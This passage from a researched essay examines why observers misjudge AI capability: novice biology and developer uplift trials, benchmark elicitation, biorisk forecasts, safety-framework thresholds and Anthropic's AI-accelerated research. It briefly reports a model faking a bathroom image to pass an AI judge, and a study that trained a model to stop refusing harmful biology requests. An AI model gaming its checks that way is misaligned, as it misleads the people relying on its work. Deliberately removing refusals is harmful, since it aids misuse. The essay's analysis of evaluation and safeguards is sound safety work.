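Seeing an algorithm make mistakes also puts people off it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, in one task about how well business students would do, and paid them based on accuracy. Participants who had watched the model at work were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. They forgave a human more easily for the same mistakes. But people don't distrust algorithms from the start. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm.

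Dietvorst and his colleagues did measure confidence in what a machine could do, so theirs is the most relevant of these experiments. But their statistical model never changed. Nobody seems to have tested whether someone who saw GPT-4o make a mistake in 2024 still expects less from its successors, which is the important question for the awareness lag.

People also rate the same work lower when they think AI made it. Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed participants pictures that were all made by AI but randomly labelled as the work of a person or of AI. Participants liked the pictures with the AI label less and found them less beautiful, profound and valuable. The experiment measured appreciation, so we can only guess whether the labels also affect beliefs about what AI can do. Someone may value a picture less because nobody laboured over it and still know that AI can produce it.

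Finally, people may redefine intelligence whenever a machine succeeds. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet". Santoro and Monin (2023) found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human qualities as more essential to being human than did people who had read about something else. That finding concerns what people value in humans, which can change without anyone misjudging a model. A new definition can also be an honest correction, if a machine's success shows that a task required less than everyone thought. To distinguish an honest correction from a shifting standard, sceptics would have to write down in advance what would change their minds.

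### When doubt is rational

Observers also have good reasons to doubt what AI companies announce. The companies profit when people believe them, they choose which results to publish, and some past claims turned out to be false. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which such an announcement should change a person's mind:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

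Suppose an observer gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a new model can do something remarkable. She thinks the company would announce the capability 90% of the time if the model had it and 40% if it didn't. An independent team would confirm a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 10%.

| What she learns | Chance if true | Chance if false | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 20% |
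| The company announces it | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| An independent team then confirms it | 80% | 10% | 82% |
| Or the team tries and fails | 20% | 90% | 11% |

After the announcement, the observer still thinks the claim is probably false. If it is true, her belief is out of date, but her reasoning was sound. A second press release from the same company shouldn't change her mind much more, because if the first was wrong, the second is probably wrong for the same reason. Some awareness lag is unavoidable for anyone who doesn't believe every claim they hear.

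Waiting for an independent test of a claim does little harm if the test comes soon. At METR's latest doubling time, the best models' time horizon grows by about 9% in the two weeks or so that a test takes, but tenfold in a year. So caution becomes a mistake when the independent result is out and the observer hasn't looked at it, or has looked and kept her old opinion.

Observers also err when they treat the absence of a replication as a failed one. If outsiders have no access to the model, they can't confirm the claim whether it is true or false, so the estimated probability that it is true should stay at 36%. An official planning for the model's effects shouldn't round that down to zero.

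The right amount of doubt depends on how easily others could expose a false claim. A company would rarely announce a computer-checked proof that doesn't work, because anyone can run the checker. If it would do so only 2% of the time, the same observer should go from 20% to 92% after a single announcement. Her starting figure also matters. If her 20% came from experience with models from a year ago, and a better-informed person would have started at 50%, the original announcement should have taken her to 69%.

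An observer who discounts claims of success should also discount reports of failure. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't do a task, and that a capable model would still fail a particular test 40% of the time because of a poor harness, a small token budget or a wrong answer key. One failure should lower her belief that the model can do the task from 50% to 29%. If she discounts every announcement but treats every failed test as proof that the model can't do the task, her estimate of what AI can do will be too low, even if each doubt seemed reasonable.

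## Where observers overestimate AI instead

Observers who rely too much on benchmark results can overestimate what AI will do for its users. By early 2025, AI was beating most biologists on written tests of practical knowledge. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a February note from METR (2026). The nonprofit Active Site then tested whether such models would let beginners do the laboratory work.

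### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the techniques involved. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone got four hours of training in using AI, then eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory with hardly any instructions. The three core tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used in the trial can't reproduce by itself. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

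Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it. It also gives the results for each task.

| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
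| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference for growing cells was significant (80% against 62.5%). The AI group also grew its cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

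The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

| Group | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
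| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The forecasters clearly expected too many novices to succeed with AI. Four out of 77 succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 13%, well below the 27% they forecast. The result also rules out a gain of 15 percentage points, the difference between their two medians. But it doesn't rule out that AI doubles a beginner's small chance of success. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

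The virologists were furthest off, mainly because they overestimated novices. After years in a laboratory, they may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their median estimates imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the trial's own rough estimate for the core tasks.

### What held the novices back

The result may be partly due to *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire through practice and can't easily put into words, such as how to recognise healthy cells under a microscope. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. But tacit knowledge can't explain all of it, because AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on such knowledge. The AI group also did no better than the other group at the first step of assembling DNA, choosing the right pieces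 from a list, which is purely computational.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' conversations and notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

| Stage of the DNA task, AI group | People |
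|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and they had carried it out equally well, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan despite bad advice were probably more capable than the rest. Still, the models' mistakes account for part of the disappointing result. Anyone who inferred from the written tests that AI could reliably plan this work overestimated its capability as well as its usefulness.

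The participants also didn't make full use of the models. METR pointed out that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although o3 and competing models could comment on a photograph of a failing experiment. Some participants hardly used AI at all. But those who used it more, or who uploaded more images, did not do significantly better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped much.

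Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices, and that they handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find a larger benefit, but nobody seems to have published one yet. After seeing the first result, the forecasters expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since they are applying a result from mid-2025 models to much better ones.

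### Software developers

In programming, too, experts expected more help from AI than researchers measured. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers and had them list 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

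The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, while AI researchers had predicted a cut of 38% and the developers a cut of 24%. After doing the tasks, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The laboratory novices judged AI's help differently from the developers. Those who had it came to think less of it over the eight weeks, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped. A likely reason is that novices can see when their cells have died, whereas a developer doesn't find out how long the same task would have taken without AI.

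The developers also knew their own code well, which left less time for AI to save. METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project, so a model with a two-hour horizon can still be little help to a developer who would finish in 20 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours.

METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change, and METR considers the data unreliable.

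Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. So the study was missing many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it doesn't know by how much.

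To avoid this problem, METR gave every participant in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) the same task and some form of AI. They had eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training program run faster. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This pilot compared only two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The task also suited AI because a computer could measure the result. But if four months of progress made that much difference on such a task, the slowdown of early 2025 is poor evidence about developers at the end of 2026.

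### Claude Mythos Preview

A single model can exceed expectations in one ability and fall short of its publicity in another. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's June review found the model well ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them. Observers who dismissed Anthropic's announcement as marketing therefore underestimated the model's ability to exploit flaws, but taking the announcement as proof of a leap in every kind of hacking went beyond the evidence.

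Exploiting a flaw, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack, is also easier to measure than finding one. An attack on a test system either works or fails, but the value of a newly found flaw depends on whether it is serious and whether an older model or an ordinary program would have found it too. The gain in finding flaws may therefore be large even if it is unclear.

The restriction was weak evidence of what the model could do, because a company deciding whether to withhold a model also considers how people might misuse it and how well its safeguards work. By June Anthropic had released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with extra safeguards in Fable against misuse in biology and hacking.

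### Why high scores bring smaller benefits

These cases fit a broader pattern in which forecasters have often underestimated how well AI will do on benchmarks, as they did with competition mathematics, and overestimated how much it will help people in practice. The second part of the pattern is less certain because there are far fewer trials with people than benchmarks. It also has exceptions. The forecasters who were nearly right about several benchmarks for 2025 expected AI companies to earn only half the revenue they did.

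Observers overestimate AI partly because benchmarks favor tasks with clear feedback, such as programming. Freelance design work has no reliable automatic check, as researchers found with the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real paid projects such as product designs, floor plans and animated advertisements. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace these judges with an AI that the researchers had adjusted to agree with human verdicts on earlier models. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice. An office that uses AI to check AI's work could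 overestimate it in the same way.

Real work also requires people to decide what to do next, whereas the writer of a test question has already made that decision for the model. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a certain point and asked for the next step. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 41% of the grading criteria. Agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A novice, unlike an expert, wouldn't know which hint to give. The score may slightly understate the agents' ability, because the criteria follow what the laboratory decided, and another choice might have been as good.

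Even when AI does its part well, the rest of the job can limit the benefit. Suppose AI does a share f of a job s times as fast as before, and the remainder takes as long as ever. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI does half of a job 10 times as fast, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI does its half 100 times as fast, the whole job goes just under twice as fast. But if AI does 90% of the job 10 times as fast, the whole job goes 5.3 times as fast. A much better model may therefore bring little benefit until people reorganise the work so that the model can do more of it.

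### Whether people and organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop a general position on such limits. They consider AI a transformative technology, but argue that how fast it transforms society will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. A hospital that buys a better model, for example, still has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

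This position doesn't require a low opinion of the models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), the essay that began the debate, Narayanan and Kapoor also counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. When GPT-5 disappointed many people, they warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that anyone who had adopted their view for that reason might not have understood it. A reader who cites them as evidence that AI can't do much has confused usefulness with capability.

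The strongest reply is that AI can remove some of the limits itself, and that AI companies can speed up their own research with very little change in the outside world. In its November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. Anthropic had also reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher achieves. Even on this optimistic reading, the benefit grew far less than the amount of code.

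This reply is convincing about AI research but less so about the rest of the economy. AI can help most easily at a company whose staff write software all day and know the models better than anyone. Even there, METR (2026) thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Faster research at Anthropic doesn't make a hospital change its procedures sooner, though it does mean a better model is available each time the hospital considers adopting one.

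Revenue is better evidence that AI is becoming useful outside AI companies. Epoch AI suggested that revenue growth might mean AI was becoming useful faster than optimists or sceptics had predicted. But customers pay for what they believe helps them, and the developers in METR's study believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The forecasters who expected too little revenue also expected the public to react faster than it did. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did.

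Kapoor and colleagues are probably right about most organisations for the next few years. How long that lasts depends on whether a large share of work still needs people, and the Remote Labor Index suggests that this share can shrink quickly.

### How quickly sceptical evidence ages

When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. This was a fair result and a good corrective to high scores on other benchmarks.

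| Best published result | Model | Share of projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anyone who still quotes the first figure is using a number that is now too low by a factor of more than 16. But the best model still falls short on almost 60% of projects, so it would be equally wrong to conclude that AI can replace freelancers.

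Better elicitation explains some of the rise. By mid-2026 the researchers were giving each model over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI that criticised the work until it improved. They spent up to $150 per project on Fable 5. A company could do all this too, so the later scores are closer to what AI can do under the best practical conditions. Some of the 2025 models could probably have scored above 2.5% with better elicitation.

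The formula for estimating the error in an old belief doesn't work here, because it relies on time horizons, which assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found no such relation among freelance projects. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe music or test a video game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Someone has to rerun the test to find out how outdated a sceptical result of this kind is.

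### Distinguishing low usefulness from low capability

AI may be able to do a task even when it doesn't help the people who do that task. Researchers can check this by testing the model without the person. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of a set of cases correctly whether or not they have AI. If the model alone gets 90% of the same cases right, it has the ability, and the doctors are ignoring good advice or asking bad questions. An observer who rates the model's capability low would then be wrong, even though it isn't useful to these doctors. If the model alone gets 60% right, even with good prompts, tools and a generous budget, low estimates of both that model's capability and its usefulness to the doctors are probably correct.

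The model's contribution is harder to isolate in laboratory work, because a language model can't do the physical steps itself. One test would be to have an experienced technician follow the model's instructions without correcting them. If the experiment works, the advice was good enough and the novices failed because of poor technique. If it fails, the advice was probably at fault. Rodriguez and colleagues looked instead for the first wrong step in each participant's records, which was cheaper, and found that bad advice and poor technique both contributed to the failures.

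Another test would be to train the users and change nothing else. If people do much better with the same model after a month of practice, the earlier result reflected their inexperience. If practice makes no difference but a newer model does, the old model was the limit. METR's fixed-task pilot varied the model in this way. A repeat of the Active Site trial could vary both the model and the training. Some novices would use 2025 models and others current ones, and half of each group would get much more training.

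## How outdated beliefs distort risk assessment

Any estimate of how dangerous AI is depends on a belief about what AI can do. If that belief is out of date, the estimate will usually be wrong, even if the person understands the danger itself well. The clearest example comes from biology, because one group of experts estimated both how risky a certain AI ability would be and when AI would acquire it.

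### The virology forecast

In a Forecasting Research Institute study published in July 2025, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated this chance under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research.

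The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology. Virologists with internet access answer only about 22% of these questions correctly on average, even in their own specialties.

The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. In April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped create the test, found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it.

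The experts answered between December 2024 and February 2025, TIME reported. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December but didn't release it until April. Some form of the model therefore existed during most of the survey, but respondents couldn't try it and nobody had published its score on this test. That version could probably have matched the virologists already, though OpenAI's work after December may have contributed to the April result. The median respondent expected to wait at least five years for a capability that was at most a few months away.

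### From a wrong date to a wrong risk

Suppose an observer accepts the median expert's two figures and gives a probability p that AI can already match the top team. If 0.3% is the risk when it can't, then

risk = (1 − p) × 0.3% + p × 1.5%

| Belief that AI has the ability | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30% |
| 10% | 0.42% |
| 50% | 0.90% |
| 100% | 1.50% |

An observer who thinks the ability is 10% likely to exist calculates a risk of 0.42%. One who knows about the o3 result calculates 1.5%, more than three times as much, even though both agree on how dangerous the ability is.

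The effect on a single expert could be larger. The overall estimate of 0.3% already included some chance that AI would reach the level by early 2026. If an expert put that chance at 10%, her estimate if AI did not reach that level must have been about 0.17%, and learning of the o3 result should raise her overall estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%, a factor of five. She could not have put the chance above 20% without contradicting herself, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

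But the median expert isn't a person, and medians don't combine in this way. Three invented experts show what can go wrong.

| Expert | Risk without the ability | Risk with it | Risk if the ability is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.24% |
| B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| C | 2% | 4% | 2.2% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The medians match the study's figures, yet expert B thinks the ability makes no difference, and expert C thinks it only doubles the risk. At a probability of 10%, the group's median is 0.3%, but the formula gives 0.42%. Only the individual answers could show how much each expert would have revised their estimate.

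The 1.5% is also hard to interpret. The experts' median was lower, at 1.25%, when they assumed instead that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, even though that would be a much more direct danger than a high test score. Perhaps they took a high score by early 2026 as a sign that AI was advancing quickly and would be far more capable by 2028. In that case, much of the 1.5% reflects what they expected of later models rather than the ability to answer these questions.

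A test score doesn't measure uplift, the added ability a model gives someone to cause harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used only the questions without images. According to the report, the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. In the Active Site trial, novices got no clear benefit from models of o3's generation.

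### What a later panel believed

The institute surveyed another 77 people after Active Site contacted it in August 2025, when the o3 result had been public for months. These superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists had predicted the outcome of Active Site's trial. The group's median for 2028 was again 0.3%, Parry and colleagues report. This survey used a slightly wider definition that also counted outbreaks causing a trillion dollars of damage, which should have raised the figure if anything. After 65 of the participants learned that AI hadn't clearly helped the novices, the median fell to 0.2%.

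If the first panel's answers were a good guide to how experts react to such news, the second panel's estimate should have been closer to 1.5%. But the panels were made up of different people, and some on the second may not have known about o3's score, while others may have known and thought it unimportant. The second panel did expect more risk if AI turned out to help novices in practice. Its median estimate was 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the others, and 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded.

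Some members of the second panel may also have counted on safeguards. In the first study, the median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented *jailbreaks* (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Leading AI companies had introduced protections by then. But beliefs about safeguards can be wrong. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse, and raised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk as a result.

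An official therefore shouldn't quote 1.5% as the risk today. The second panel's answer suggests that correcting an expert's belief about capability may change their risk estimate much less than the formula implies. But an estimate of 0.3% deserves less weight if the expert thinks no model can match a team of virologists than if they know that one can and have reasons to doubt that it matters.

### Capability thresholds

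AI developers assess their own models' risks under *safety frameworks*, written policies that set safeguards according to what a model can do. A framework describes a dangerous ability, and the company tests each important new model for it. If the model has or might have the ability, the company must add protections, such as filters on certain requests or better security against theft.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), an OpenAI study, quotes this definition. The threshold concerns what people can do with the model, but most of the tests consist of questions for the model alone, so OpenAI has to judge what a given score would mean for a novice.

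A test that brings out only part of a model's ability can fail to show that the model has crossed a risk threshold. In AISI's tests, the best models could do hacking tasks that take an expert about two hours when given a small token budget, and 14 hours when given a large one. If a framework required stronger safeguards at ten hours, a company that tested with the small budget would think its model was at a fifth of the threshold when it had already passed it.

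A model's refusals can also hide its abilities. In the OpenAI study, researchers trained one of the company's open-weight models to be as dangerous as possible in biology. Its scores rose partly because it stopped refusing harmful requests and partly because it became more capable. The researchers didn't give rival open-weight models the same training or tools, and they acknowledged that this underestimated the rivals. This was a cautious error for judging whether OpenAI's model would add to the danger from models already available, because it made OpenAI's model look worse by comparison. But anyone using the same scores to judge how dangerous the rivals are would underestimate the danger.

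A *safety margin* allows for what a test misses by triggering safeguards below the dangerous level. The margin also has to cover progress until the next assessment:

warning level = dangerous level / (elicitation factor × growth factor)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, better elicitation could double the measured horizon, and the company will reassess in three months. At METR's latest doubling time, the best models' horizon would grow by a factor of 1.8 by then. The warning level should therefore be 40 / (2 × 1.8), or about 11 hours. Both factors are hard to estimate, especially the elicitation factor for the newest models, whose abilities Kinniment and colleagues describe as increasingly hard to measure.

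Companies don't follow a common rule for such margins, and Teran notes in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* that there are no universal standards for which capabilities to restrict or which safeguards to use. Anthropic applied a margin of sorts in May 2025, when it turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological weapons. It had not established that the model had reached that threshold.

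### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a company model could meet it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. AI has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend has to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

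The word "expect" gives Anthropic extra time. Benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after it has produced better models. If the pace of progress has doubled and the company notices six months late, it has already made a year's worth of progress at the old pace in that time.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about this risk and neglected acceleration short of full automation. Anthropic revised the threshold before its next report (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026). By August, the company's best task-based tests had saturated, so they could no longer measure further improvement in its models.

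In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

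METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

METR's separate October assessment shows how uncertain the measurement is. The main benchmark measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

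| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same index, models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

These ranges are so wide that the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the acceleration. The policy's test is stricter because it compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, still concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but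 had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

A doubling of progress sounds modest, and Cotra shows why it isn't. Training compute and better methods both improve models, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If their work and this experimental compute matter equally, speeding up the researchers by a factor of s speeds up the discovery of better methods by only the square root of s:

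necessary speed-up of researchers = (speed-up of methods)² = 2² to 3² = 4 to 9

Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as progress continues. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The polls were rough, so the close match may be a coincidence, and the calculated figure depends heavily on the assumption about experimental compute. But the calculation explains how staff could feel ten times faster while the models improved only twice as fast.

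Many well-informed people expected less acceleration than occurred. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised and thought they should have expected it, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. But the public evidence was ambiguous, and anyone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation much less plausible.

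Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly by saying that the details were commercially sensitive.

Anthropic's account of the risk changed twice in the documents it filed for its stock market listing. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it wrote that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold. The next day it announced that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner notes, these two positions are compatible, because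 the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the research is heading. But Anthropic had redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, so outsiders can't check the expectations behind that decision.

### A missed threshold and a false alarm

A company that misses a threshold leaves people exposed to a danger it had promised to guard against. A company that raises a false alarm pays for safeguards it didn't need, and a virologist working on a vaccine may find that the model refuses to help her. Let c be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. The company should add the safeguards if c × M is greater than (1 − c) × F, which means

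c > F / (F + M)

If a miss would be 20 times as costly as a false alarm, a 5% chance of a crossing is enough.

This rule also determines the size of the margin. Suppose better elicitation raises a model's score on some test by an average of 10 points, and the gain is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The company should then act when the measured score comes within the following distance of the threshold.

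| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Chance of a crossing that justifies action | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 10 points |
| 5 times | 17% | 15 points |
| 20 times | 5% | 18 points |
| 100 times | 1% | 22 points |

Even if the two errors are equally bad, the company needs a margin of 10 points, because its test usually underestimates what the model can do by that much. The margin grows slowly as a miss becomes worse relative to a false alarm. People who disagree about whether a miss is 20 or 100 times as bad would set margins only about 4 points apart, so measuring the elicitation gap may be more useful than arguing about how bad a miss is.

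The median expert's estimates imply that, if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, jailbreak protection and DNA screening together would reduce the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people by 0.85 percentage points. That would save an average of at least 850 lives a year. An AI company controls only the jailbreak protection, and the premise is far from what Active Site found. Still, the figures help explain why a small chance that AI has crossed such a threshold can justify considerable inconvenience.

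It also matters whether the company can correct its mistake. It can remove an unnecessary filter the next day, but if it publishes a model's weights and then discovers a dangerous ability, it can't get the copies back, and users can train the safeguards away. A company should therefore leave a larger safety margin before an open-weight release than before offering the same model through its own website.

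For AI research, a false alarm currently seems to have fairly mild consequences. Anthropic's plans for when its threshold is reached include recording critical development work, watching for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems, and doing more research on security and alignment. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't commit to adopting them on its own. A generous margin is easy to justify when crossing the threshold mostly means closer monitoring. The company would need stronger evidence if crossing it meant stopping research.

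A margin can also be too large if the test already gives an early warning. A company that set its biological threshold at the score of a top virology team, and then subtracted 18 points, would restrict models weaker than those that gave Active Site's novices no clear benefit. A trial with novices measures the danger better than a written test but takes much longer. Active Site published its results about six months after the trial ended, and at METR's latest rate the best models' time horizon triples in that time. A company that relied on such trials would need a smaller margin for what the test misses but a larger one for AI progress while it waits for results.

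## How outdated beliefs affect the timing of governance

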